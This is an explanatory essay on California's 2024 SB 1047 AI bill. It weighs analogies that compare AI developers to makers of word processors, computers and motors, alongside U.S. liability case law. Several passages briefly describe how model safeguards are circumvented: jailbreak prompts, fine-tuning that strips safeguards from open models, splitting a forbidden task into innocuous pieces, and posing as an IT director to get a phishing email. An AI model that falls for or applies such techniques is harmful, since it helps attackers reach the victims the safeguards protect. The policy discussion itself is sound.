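# Tool-maker analogies in the SB 1047 debate over responsibility for AI misuse

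## What SB 1047 would have made developers answer for

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill covering the most expensive artificial intelligence (AI) models. It would have required the companies that train these models to take reasonable care that the models did not cause mass casualties or comparable harm, or substantially help someone else cause it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill and introduced it on February 7. The Assembly passed it on August 28 and the Senate on August 29, according to the official final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

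Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not argue in the message that developers should be free of responsibility for what strangers do with their models, although opponents of the bill had pressed that argument for months.

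One argument against holding developers responsible is that people can misuse almost any useful tool, and when they do, we ordinarily blame them rather than the manufacturer. The California Chamber of Commerce, whose objections appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), wrote that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm", since a developer could not foresee every harmful use, let alone block it. Both sides used comparisons, asking whether the maker of a word processor, a motor, a car, a gun or a chemical is responsible for what a stranger does with it. To judge these comparisons, one has to know what the bill required of developers and when each comparison was made, because the text changed a good deal between February and August.

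### The harms on the list

The bill imposed duties on the developer of a "covered model". A developer is the company that trains a model, not the people who later use or modify it. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing, or if it was a large and costly "fine-tune" (further training) of such a model. The duties extended to "covered model derivatives", meaning copies of a covered model, whether unmodified, modified or combined with other software.

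Section 22602(g) of the final text lists what it calls critical harms. Each one counts only if a covered model or a derivative caused it or "materially enabled" it. The bill leaves that phrase undefined, and commentators have read it as a substantial contribution that falls short of causing the harm. The list has four items:

1. Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, whether the model contributed to making the weapon or to using it.
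2. Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model either conducted the attack or provided precise instructions for it.
3. Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. The crime must be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and the conduct must result in death, great bodily injury or damage to or loss of property.
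4. Other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

These thresholds are high. If a gang had used a covered model to write ransomware that cost a hospital chain $40 million, the attack would not have caused any of the listed harms. The cyberattack clause would also have excluded general programming help, whatever the damage, because the model had to conduct the attack or give precise instructions for it. The clause on "other grave harms" has the loosest wording and would have left a court to decide which harms were comparable. The bill also puts no number on "mass casualties".

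The bill's clauses on weapons and cyberattacks mostly cover misuse, in which a person sets out to do harm and the model helps, but its clause on autonomous crime covers a model that does the harm with little or no human direction. A comparison with a hammer or a typewriter does not fit that clause, since those tools need a person to use them.

The list is followed by three exclusions. The first excludes harms caused by information that a model outputs, if an ordinary person could reasonably have got that information from sources other than a covered model. The second excludes harms caused by a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to cause the harm. The third excludes harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

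That last exclusion looks circular, since the definition already requires a model to have caused or materially enabled the harm. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, explained its purpose in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* using the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model until it is highly dangerous. He reasoned that if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, and the developer's model was no help, ordinary law would not hold the developer to have caused or materially enabled the harm. The exclusion confirms that the bill kept to this rule. If the developer's model did help materially, the developer would still have to answer for the harm, even if the criminal had modified the model. Calvin advocated for the bill, so his explanation is good evidence of what its drafters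 meant but weaker evidence of how a court would have read it.

### What a developer had to do

Some of the duties would have begun before training. A developer would have had to protect the model against theft and unauthorized access, be able to shut down the copies it controlled, and write, follow and publish (with redactions) a "safety and security protocol" that included a procedure for testing the model. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General.

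The central duty was to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm. Reasonable care means the precautions that a reasonable person would take, given how likely the harm is, how large it would be and what it would cost to prevent. The bill named four things for a court to look at:

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
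- how it compared with the protocols of developers of comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks

All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive". A developer that did as much as its competitors would have had a good argument, though a court could still have found the whole industry careless.

Besides imposing a duty of care, the bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model or a derivative if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers also could not have used such a model themselves, except for training, evaluation or compliance with the law. Because the prohibition covered only unreasonable risks, developers would not have had to prove that a model was harmless. Lawyers usually judge whether a risk is reasonable by weighing it against the benefits of the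 activity and the cost of making it safer. Suppose a model refused requests for weapons designs, but a skilled team could defeat the refusals after months of work. Whether the prohibition applied would have depended on how likely such an attempt was, how much the team would gain from it, and what better safeguards were available and at what cost.

The bill left enforcement to the Attorney General. It gave disaster victims no new right to sue, but left their existing rights intact. Its only private remedy was for employees, who could ask a court for an injunction under the bill's whistleblower rules. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the final text, caps the civil penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for any later violation at 30 percent.

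For a model with $100 million of training compute, the bottom of the range (strictly, the cost had to exceed that sum), the maximum penalty is $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, the maximums are $100 million and $300 million. The maximum penalty therefore rises with the cost of training compute, regardless of the size of the disaster. A first penalty of $10 million is 2 percent of $500 million, the smallest sum in the list of critical harms.

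Besides the penalty, the Attorney General could claim monetary damages, which the bill did not cap, as well as punitive damages and legal fees. Together, these exposed developers to more liability than the penalty did. The bill also voided any contract clause that shifted this liability to users in exchange for access, so developers could not avoid it through their terms of service.

A civil penalty also required that the violation cause death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or create an imminent threat to public safety. The Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes the final bill as allowing suits only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. The bill's text is somewhat broader. A single death caused by the developer's violation could have been enough for a penalty, and the clause on injunctions does not require harm. However, Calvin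 pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the practical difference may have been small.

### Four ideas from tort law

"Reasonable care" comes from tort law, which lets injured people sue those they hold responsible. Four ideas from tort law recur in the comparisons with other products.

Under negligence law, people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A shopkeeper who leaves a spill on the floor all afternoon must compensate a customer who slips on it. California's Civil Code has long made people responsible for injuries that their "want of ordinary care or skill" causes others, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing that year, listed this rule among the existing laws relevant to the bill.

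SB 1047 would not have imposed strict liability, which applies regardless of how careful the defendant was. Under strict liability, a bottler pays when a defective bottle bursts in a customer's hand, even if its inspections were excellent. A developer that met its duties and released a model without unreasonable risk would not have violated SB 1047, even if a disaster had followed.

Foreseeable misuse is improper use that a maker could reasonably expect. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair maker has to consider standing as well as sitting.

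A superseding cause is a later act, often a crime, that relieves an earlier actor of legal responsibility. If a builder leaves a trench unfenced and one passer-by deliberately throws another into it, a court may well hold only the attacker legally responsible. But a crime does not always have this effect. A hotel clerk who gives a stranger the key to a guest's room cannot expect to escape blame if the stranger steals from the guest, because the rule about keys exists to prevent theft.

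Much of the disagreement over AI misuse is about whether a developer is more like the builder or the clerk. A developer would naturally argue that a terrorist who uses its model is a superseding cause. For the harms it listed, SB 1047 treated the developer as more like the clerk. Saying that a model "materially enabled" an attack implies that someone else carried it out, so the attacker's guilt alone could not have cleared the developer.

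### How the wording changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), a legislative tracking page, lists twelve versions of the bill: the introduced text of February 7, ten amended versions between March 20 and August 22, and the final version of September 3. The parts of the wording that matter most for the tool-maker analogies are the name for the danger, the standard developers would have had to meet, and the treatment of help that a wrongdoer could have found elsewhere.

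| Text | The danger | The developer's standard | Help available elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 | Hazardous capability | Reasonably exclude the possibility | Harm must be significantly more difficult without a covered model |
| June 5 | Hazardous capability | Reasonable assurance | Same test |
| Committee proposal of June 18 | Critical harm | Reasonable assurance | Exception for publicly accessible information |
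| Amendments announced August 15 | Critical harm | Reasonable care | Exception limited to what an ordinary person could reasonably get |

The March version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee summarized it, would have required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. Without this determination, a developer could still train the model, but only under a set of safeguards. A developer also had to certify its determination under penalty of perjury.

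The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version of June 5, softened the test to "reasonable assurance" and added that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The developer still had to make the determination, by then called the "limited duty exemption", before training. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer would have to judge a model before training it but could not judge it without testing it. The Assembly committee also found the arrangement confusing, and proposed at its hearing on June 18 to abolish the exemption. From then on, every developer of a covered model would have the same duties.

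The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the bill around "critical harm" and created the exception for public information. Until then, the text had counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The committee thought this too generous. It explained in its analysis that a robot that went on a stabbing spree might fall outside the bill, because the robot's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife. Wiener and the sponsors replied that they had only meant to exempt information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore limited the exemption to information, and admitted that the new wording was imperfect. The exception almost certainly entered the bill on June 20, because the June 5 text lacks it, the committee's proposal includes it,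 and the next printed version is dated June 20.

The last big revision came in August. Calvin's overview, dated August 15, lists the main changes: "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout, the public-information exception gained its reference to an "ordinary person", and the model now had to have caused or *materially* enabled a harm, where the June text had only "enabled". The revision also removed penalties for perjury and a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The AI company Anthropic had asked for many of these changes, according to the blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. The printed bill was amended to match on August 19 and 22.

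Whether an analogy fit the bill depends on when it was made. Someone who protested in April that no toolmaker has to rule out misuse before building the tool was describing that month's bill fairly well, setting aside the alternative route through safeguards. By September the same protest was inaccurate, because the bill required reasonable care, a standard that already applies to toolmakers. From March onward, the bill contained some answer to the objection that a criminal could have found the same help elsewhere. The early answer was in one respect more favorable to developers, because it covered help of every kind and not only information.

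### Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz and the law already in force

Supporters and critics of the bill exchanged letters that summer about whether it would have created a new responsibility or spelled out an old one. On July 1 Wiener wrote to two of its most vocal critics, the startup investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). His letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), said that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer under tort law in California and in most if not all other states. He argued that the liability in SB 1047 was "profoundly smaller and more narrow". Only the Attorney General could sue, only the developer of a covered model could be sued, and only after the developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe had followed.

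Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied in a letter of August 2 that existing liability was limited, because a contract between developer and user governs most software, and California courts generally do not let people sue in negligence over purely financial losses that a contract already covers. The firm argued that SB 1047 would add a long list of costly obligations when no standard measures of AI safety existed for an auditor to apply. The bill would also let the Attorney General seek "massive penalties" and the shutdown or deletion of a model. The letter noted that federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or to mount large cyberattacks. It then made a legal version of the toolmaker's argument, that lawmakers should penalize bad conduct instead of singling out a technology.

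Neither letter is quite right. The bill's July 1 text still allowed the Attorney General to seek civil penalties without showing any harm, and only the August amendments added the condition Wiener described, or something close to it. His claim about tort law is correct but incomplete. Brookings agreed that the duty of reasonable care already applied to AI developers, but a victim who sued would still have had to persuade a court that the developer owed care to strangers and that the attacker's crime was not a superseding cause. In 2024 it was far from settled how courts would rule on either point.

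The firm's argument from contracts is weak where the bill mattered most, because the victims of a nerve gas attack lose much more than money and have no contract with the developer. It is stronger for cyberattacks, where much of a $500 million loss might come from interrupted business. The firm's argument about the bill's obligations was also stronger, since ordinary tort law does not make a company publish a safety protocol, hire an auditor every year or pay the state a percentage of its computing costs. Some of its other complaints no longer applied within weeks, because the August amendments dropped the perjury penalty and stopped naming shutdown and deletion as remedies.

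SB 1047 seems to be a bill that would have added paperwork, audits and a public enforcer to a duty to be careful that already existed, at least in principle. Whether that duty should apply to misuse by strangers is a separate question, which the comparisons with other products are meant to settle.

### Five questions for every comparison

The final text suggests five questions to put to each of them.

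1. How much did the tool contribute? The bill reached only harms that a model caused or materially enabled. A product that played some small part in a crime, as the getaway driver's shoes did, would not qualify.
2. Was the same help available elsewhere? The exception for public information makes this a formal test for what a model tells people. For other kinds of help the final text has no separate exception, and the point would have come in, if at all, through the meaning of "materially enabled".
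3. What precautions could the maker afford? Reasonable care depends on cost as well as danger. A company that spends $100 million on training can pay for a good deal of testing, and it may also be able to refuse a request at the moment somebody makes it, which few manufacturers can do.
4. Who changed or controlled the tool after release? The bill limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but its duty to take reasonable care extended to modified copies in other hands. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.
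5. How severe was the harm? The list begins at mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, $500 million of damage. A comparison with a product whose worst misuse kills one person may still be instructive about responsibility in general, but it concerns a kind of harm that SB 1047 did not ask developers to prevent.

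## Word processors and personal computers

Jeremy Howard runs Answer.AI, a research lab, and created fastai, a widely used software library for training AI systems. On April 29, 2024, he sent the legislators behind SB 1047 a comment opposing the bill. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, he called a model a "general purpose piece of software" and compared it with word processors, calculators and web browsers. He argued that the creator of a model cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it to do harm, any more than the maker of a word processor can. He predicted that if the law made the creators of such tools liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could create them. He wanted the state to regulate the use of AI in risky areas, such as healthcare and criminal justice, and to leave the development of models alone.

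Dean Ball, a policy analyst and newsletter writer, made a similar argument about personal computers at least three times as the bill changed. In February, in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, he asked whether Apple could guarantee that nobody would cause substantial harm with a MacBook, particularly one it had not yet built. He answered that it obviously could not, since every cybercrime requires a computer. In April, the economics blog Marginal Revolution published an email from Ball as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). In it, he asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have bothered to found Apple in the 1970s if they had had to guarantee, at the risk of jail, that their computers would play no part in serious crimes.

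The August version, in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, is the best known. Ball imagined a bill "just like SB 1047" at the launch of the Macintosh in 1984, which would have made a computer's manufacturer legally responsible for any major harm someone did with it. He concluded that the computing industry would be worse today. That may well be true of the bill he imagined, but California passed a very different one. A bill that matched California's would have required Apple to take reasonable care against mass casualties and a few comparable disasters, and to assess whether the Macintosh was reasonably capable of materially enabling one. Apple could have completed the assessment quickly, though the audits and the published safety protocol would have taken longer.

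Ball also conceded that AI might be nothing like the computer, and that models might become so dangerous that releasing them without extensive testing would be wildly irresponsible. In that case, he wrote, something like the amended bill would be among the "lightest touch" ways of reducing foreseeable harms. He did not believe AI had reached that point by August 2024, and he thought public policy should react to known facts. His objection therefore depended on what models could do at the time, and new evidence could overturn it.

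Jerry Hildenbrand, an editor at a technology site, made the argument more bluntly in an Android Central column, *California's bizarre proposed AI regulations would make things worse, not better*, written just after the Assembly vote. He argued that Apple is not responsible for crimes that people commit with a MacBook, nor the toolmaker Stanley for an assault with a hammer, and so Google, Meta and OpenAI are not responsible for the misuse of their AI products. But he also wrote that companies developing AI "should do their best" to prevent illegal use, and he called reasonable security protections a great idea.

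### No guarantee and no care

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI model is a general-purpose tool, like a word processor or a computer.
2. The maker of a general-purpose tool cannot guarantee that nobody will do serious harm with it.
3. The law should not hold people liable for failing to do the impossible.
4. Therefore the law should not hold developers liable when other people misuse their models.

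The conclusion does not follow, because even if the first three premises are true and the law should not require a guarantee, it could still require some care. No pharmacist can guarantee that customers won't resell painkillers, and nobody asks for that, but pharmacists still have to check prescriptions. To reach the conclusion, an opponent of the bill also has to show that makers of general-purpose tools owe no care at all to prevent misuse, a much stronger claim that does not follow from the impossibility of a guarantee.

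Within one paragraph, Howard slid from saying what a creator cannot ensure to objecting to any liability for the creators of such tools. Hildenbrand accepted that developers should make an effort and rejected only their liability when the effort fails. Doing one's best is, if anything, a higher standard than the reasonable care the final bill required, so he disagreed with the bill less than his hammer analogy suggests.

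People disagreed about how far the bill ever demanded a guarantee. *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, a blog post replying to Ball's February piece, objected that nobody was trying to apply a standard of "my product could never be used to do harm". That was partly right, since even the first text covered only a short list of disasters, and only where they would be significantly harder to cause without the model. But the early test for avoiding the stricter safeguards, with its penalty for perjury, came close to demanding a guarantee. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, an industry group's attack on a later text that still included the perjury penalty, said that developers would have to imagine every conceivable harm that anyone might do with an app built on their model. That was an understandable exaggeration. The complaint about guarantees hardly applies to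 the final text, which required only reasonable care.

Howard's economic argument does not depend on guarantees, because even a modest duty costs money, and if it costs enough, small companies and volunteers will stop making the tool. How much this matters depends on who has to comply. The February text, as Ball quoted it, set no minimum cost for a covered model and included models that performed as well as the largest ones, so a startup that trained such a model on a small budget might have been covered. The final text covered models with more than $100 million of training compute, or fine-tunes of them costing more than $10 million. Nearly everyone who spends such sums already has a legal department, so the final text would have applied, more or less, only to the big businesses that Howard predicted could afford to comply.

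### Betamax recorders, file sharing and internet access

Opponents who liken a model to a computer can find support in a line of U.S. Supreme Court decisions. In the earliest, *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), Universal and Walt Disney Productions had sued Sony, the maker of the Betamax home video recorder, because people were taping their television programs. The Court ruled 5–4 for Sony, holding that the seller of copying equipment is not liable for its customers' copyright violations if the equipment is merely "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax easily met that standard. Even in the studios' own survey, about three-quarters of owners used it at least half the time to record a program and watch it later, which the Court considered lawful.

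The trial judge in that case had used the typewriter as an example. Selling one, he wrote, technically contributes to any infringement the buyer later commits with it, but holding sellers liable for such contributions would hamper commerce. The Supreme Court quoted the passage. EFF's *Sony Corp. of Am. v. Universal City Studios, Inc*, an entry in a legal treatise by a digital rights group, credits the ruling with protecting the makers of personal computers too. The word processor comparison therefore resembles an established legal argument, at least in copyright law.

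Some of the Court's reasons do not carry over well to AI. Sony had contact with its customers only at the sale, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers handles every request. The Court also distinguished Sony's case from a 1911 case against a company that had filmed *Ben Hur* without permission and sold the film to distributors. The justices explained that the film company was liable because it had supplied the work itself, not just the means of infringing. A model that writes out instructions also supplies content, unlike a word processor, which is only a means of writing. The parallel is imperfect because the film company had also advertised the unlawful showings.

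The Court was also cautious because a ruling against Sony would have given the studios effective control over the sale of a machine they had not invented. That concern does not arise in a disaster such as a cyberattack, because victims who sue a developer do not gain a monopoly over AI models.

A product's lawful uses do not protect a seller who promotes its unlawful ones. Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing software that people used mainly to copy music and films. According to the 2005 opinion in *MGM v. Grokster*, which FindLaw reproduces, a statistician working for the studios found that nearly 90 percent of the files on one network were copyrighted works. Both companies had courted former users of Napster, a service that copyright owners had already sued, and neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files. The Court held that anyone who distributes a device with the object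 of promoting infringement is liable for what users do with it, whatever its lawful uses. It added that *Sony* was never meant to rule out liability based on fault. A developer that advertised its model to would-be bomb makers would probably be liable under this rule, but few people expect a developer to do that.

The harm in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) was closer in gravity to the harms at issue in SB 1047. Victims of an attack in Turkey by the terrorist group ISIS sued Facebook, Google and Twitter because ISIS had used their platforms to recruit, raise money and spread its views. They sued under a 2016 law that, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023), covers anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies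 Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes the Court's observation that bad actors can also use "cell phones, email, or the internet generally". The platforms' algorithms had matched ISIS content with some users, but the Court did not regard this as active help because the algorithms sorted everyone's content. The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) quoted the Court's warning that the opposite result would expose any communications provider to liability merely for knowing that wrongdoers used its services.

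The most recent decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (March 25, 2026), goes furthest in limiting providers' liability. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years it received 163,148 notices that particular connections had been used for copyright violations. According to Sony and the other music companies that sued, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. The majority held that a provider must have intended people to infringe, which a plaintiff can prove only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a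 service tailored to it. Knowing about infringement and failing to act is not enough.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the rule far too generous. Under it, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who admits that a more scrupulous company cut him off for piracy. She would have left open liability for aiding and abetting, which requires intent to help the wrongdoer succeed. She thought courts could sometimes infer that intent from sufficiently specific knowledge. Cox lacked such knowledge because it knew which connection had been used but not who had used it.

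These cases concerned copyright or aiding and abetting, not negligence. In both fields the Court was deciding when to hold a company responsible for *someone else's* wrong, so intent or knowing assistance was central. In a negligence case, the wrong is the defendant's own carelessness. A pharmacist who hands over opioids without looking at the prescription is careless even if they don't want to help an addict or a dealer and don't know that one is involved. So a developer could be innocent of aiding a terrorist and still be negligent in releasing a model that it never tested for weapons knowledge.

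The decisions also left legislatures free to act. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the *Cox* majority seemingly rejected a test that appeals courts had used for over 50 years, under which knowledge plus a "material contribution" was enough for liability. That phrase closely resembles "materially enabled". But the majority was reluctant to extend liability partly because Congress ordinarily says so in the law when it wants one party to answer for another's violation. SB 1047 would have written its duties into California law, so the Court's reluctance to read liability into a statute that doesn't mention it is no argument against the bill.

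The cases still have some relevance. A California judge deciding whether developers owe a duty of care to strangers might share the justices' fear of making every provider police its users, and *Cox* shows that continuing contact with users does not by itself create liability, at least in copyright law. However, it helped Cox that the company could not see or directly control what subscribers were doing. The developer of a hosted model receives the request and its system produces the answer, while the developer of an open-weight model knows even less than Cox did once people have downloaded the model.

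### A plan with a missing step

Suppose a man decides to sabotage a city's water supply. He uses a word processor to write down which plant he will attack, on which night, and how he will get into the office network. He does not know how to get from that network to the machines that control the pumps, so he asks a covered model, which works out a route for that plant's equipment and gives him precise instructions. The attack succeeds and causes $600 million of damage.

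| Question | Word processor | Model |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the tool contribute? | It stored and tidied the attacker's own words | It supplied a step that he could not work out |
| Was the same help available elsewhere? | Yes, from a pencil and paper | Only if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the instructions in other sources |
| What precautions could the maker afford? | Hardly any that would help, short of reading everyone's documents | Testing for this ability before release and training the model to refuse; if hosted, monitoring for suspicious use |
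| Who controlled the tool after release? | The user, if it ran on his own computer | The developer, if hosted; the user, if open-weight |
| How severe was the harm? | $600 million | $600 million |

Both tools were used in the same attack, so severity does not distinguish them. Control distinguishes them less than it might seem to, because many word processors now run on their makers' servers, and those companies could in principle search documents for plots. Few people think the companies are negligent for not searching, probably because the word processor added nothing to the danger. Without it, the man would have written his plan by hand and attacked on the same night. Without the model, he would have had to give up, learn the missing step or find an expert willing to help him. If he could have learned that step in ten minutes from a public manual, the model was hardly more important than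 the word processor, and the exception for public information would have excluded the harm. If he would have needed months, or would never have learned it, a court could reasonably find that the model materially enabled the attack.

Even then, the developer might have taken reasonable care if it had tested the model thoroughly and trained it to refuse such requests, and the attacker had found a trick nobody anticipated.

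People can also use the same model much like a word processor. In his February piece, Ball described a hacker with poor English who tells GPT-4, an OpenAI model, that he is the IT director of a wastewater plant and needs all employees to reset their passwords. The model writes a polished email. The hacker adds a malicious link and forges the director's address himself. Ball tried the request and it worked. He thought the bill might well cover such a case. From the New World, a site that published an attack on the bill, raised a similar worry about someone combining a model's innocent emails with malware.

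Under the final text, neither developer would have faced much risk of liability. A model that writes a memo about passwords neither conducts a cyberattack nor gives precise instructions for one, and the exclusion for combined software would have applied to malware that the model did not improve. Even the February text would probably not have covered the email, since anyone fluent in English could have written it.

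Ball's example does show that an illicit request can look innocent, and that no refusal rule can catch every disguise without also blocking real IT directors. A commenter on the reply to Ball added that a user could split a forbidden task into small, harmless-looking pieces. The comparison with word processors holds here, because the great majority of people use both products for ordinary purposes and neither maker can promise that nobody will misuse them.

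The analogy fails when the user lacks knowledge and the model provides it. A word processor contains no chemistry or network engineering, so its maker has nothing dangerous to test for, but a developer can test its model by asking it for help with a nerve agent. In another exchange about this difference, one commenter pointed out that chain saw makers do not have to show that their saws pose no unreasonable risk. Another replied that the law restricts bazookas because they do pose such a risk, so somebody has to find out whether a given model is more like a chain saw or a bazooka. Calling a model a general-purpose tool does not establish how much it adds to what people can learn from books and search engines, which is an empirical question.

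### Whether juries would demand a guarantee

Opponents had a reply to the point about reasonable care. A standard can be moderate on paper and severe in court, especially when the jury already knows that people have died. Ball argued in August that the amended bill would produce "in essence, strict liability" for frontier developers, above all for those releasing open models. His reasons were specific:

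- **Safety plans:** By his reading, which he acknowledged some people disputed, Anthropic had proposed that the quality of a developer's safety plan should largely determine its liability. In the amended bill the plan was only one factor among several, so a developer could not know in advance that a good one would protect it.
- **Precise instructions:** Ball wrote that people could trick nearly all models of the time into giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack, depending on how a court defined the phrase.
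- **Annual admissions:** Every year, developers would have had to send the Attorney General an assessment of the risk that their safety protocol might be insufficient. Ball expected that the state would use these statements against the developers of open models. AGORA's copy of the final text confirms that the bill required the assessment.

He also complained that the bill did not address what should happen when a safeguard made a model less useful. This seems to be his weakest objection, because judging whether care was reasonable already involves weighing a precaution's drawbacks.

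*In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, took the opposite view. Aaronson thought the bill did "remarkably little" and, like Wiener, presumed that people could already sue a company whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. If juries turn reasonable care into a guarantee, toolmakers already face that threat and have kept making tools.

That answer doesn't fully account for the difference in risk. Makers of word processors can live with negligence law because their products almost never contribute materially to a disaster. They have not had to persuade a jury, in front of bereaved families, that their precautions were reasonable, as an AI developer might. Because the bill did not cap damages, a developer might spend far more on precautions than reasonable care requires, or decline to release a model at all. Developers of open-weight models would have the most to fear,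 because they cannot withdraw downloaded copies when someone finds a new way around the safeguards.

Ball added that broad liability waivers have been key to open-source software's success. This is perhaps the best reason to treat a model like other software. But a waiver is an agreement with the user, not with third parties such as the people who drink the city's water.

The fear of juries is therefore reasonable, but it fits poorly with the word processor comparison. A developer would face the hostile jury that Ball had in mind only if there was evidence that its model had materially enabled a catastrophe, and nobody could produce such evidence against a word processor. An opponent who worries about the jury has to assume that a model, unlike a word processor, may one day enable a catastrophe. The opponent is then making a different objection, that courts are bad at judging precautions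 after the fact.

That objection is a better argument for clearer standards than for immunity, and Ball partly agreed. After the veto he told the podcast of Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that transparency about safety plans was a good idea for the industry, partly because it "helps clarify what the reasonable care standard was going to be". If developers published their plans, a jury could compare the defendant's precautions with those of its competitors instead of judging only by the size of the disaster.

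## Electric motors and other components

*Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad* (2024) compares an AI model to a component rather than a finished tool. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online course company Coursera and runs the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote the open letter after the bill passed a key Senate vote in May.

Ng distinguished technologies, which are tools that people can apply in many ways, from applications, which are specific products that meet a customer's need. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender, dialysis machine, electric car or guided bomb that contains one is an application. He imagined a law that made motor manufacturers liable whenever anyone used a motor harmfully. Manufacturers would close or make motors too small to be very useful. This would stop the production of guided bombs, but also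 of blenders and dialysis machines. Ng thought regulators could do better by looking at applications, because they could work out what makes a blender safe and could ban certain munitions. They could not tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. He concluded that safety is a property of applications, and that the law should regulate those and leave the technology alone.

He added that models, like motors, have vastly more beneficial uses than harmful ones, and that nobody knows how to make a model that people cannot adapt to harmful uses. Further training can strip the safeguards from an open model, and he knew of no defense against that. Closed models are vulnerable to "jailbreaks", prompts that bypass a model's safeguards.

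The law Ng imagined is much harsher than any version of SB 1047, because it covers every harm and every motor. His prediction about tiny motors also fits the final text badly, because a developer could have spent just under $100 million on training compute, enough for a fairly large model, without being covered by the bill.

The argument has a more serious gap in cases of deliberate misuse. A regulator can inspect a blender because a company makes it openly and sells it in shops. Someone who builds a guided bomb at home won't submit it for approval, and using it on a crowd is already a crime, so a law that covers only applications would add little protection against most of the disasters on the bill's list. Ng's proposal works better for healthcare, another of his examples, where regulators know who is deploying the AI and can take away a license.

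From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, which also opposed the bill, quoted the motor passage from Ng's letter in full. It called for a federal law that would override state bills, separate users' liability from researchers', and give language model developers "good samaritan" protections. Ng did not ask for immunity in the letter.

### Whether safety belongs to models

Ng credited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, with the claim that safety is a property of applications. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* appeared in March 2024 in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that, "with a few exceptions", nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone, because the answer depends on where and how people use it.

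Their main example, like Ball's, is a phishing email, which looks innocent but tricks its reader into opening something harmful. The danger is in the attachment or the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model would have to refuse to write any emails to avoid writing phishing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about biological weapons. Information about pathogens is already on the internet, they wrote, and the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. Most of the questions an attacker would ask concern bioengineering in general, so a model would have to refuse them all to rule out helping an attacker.

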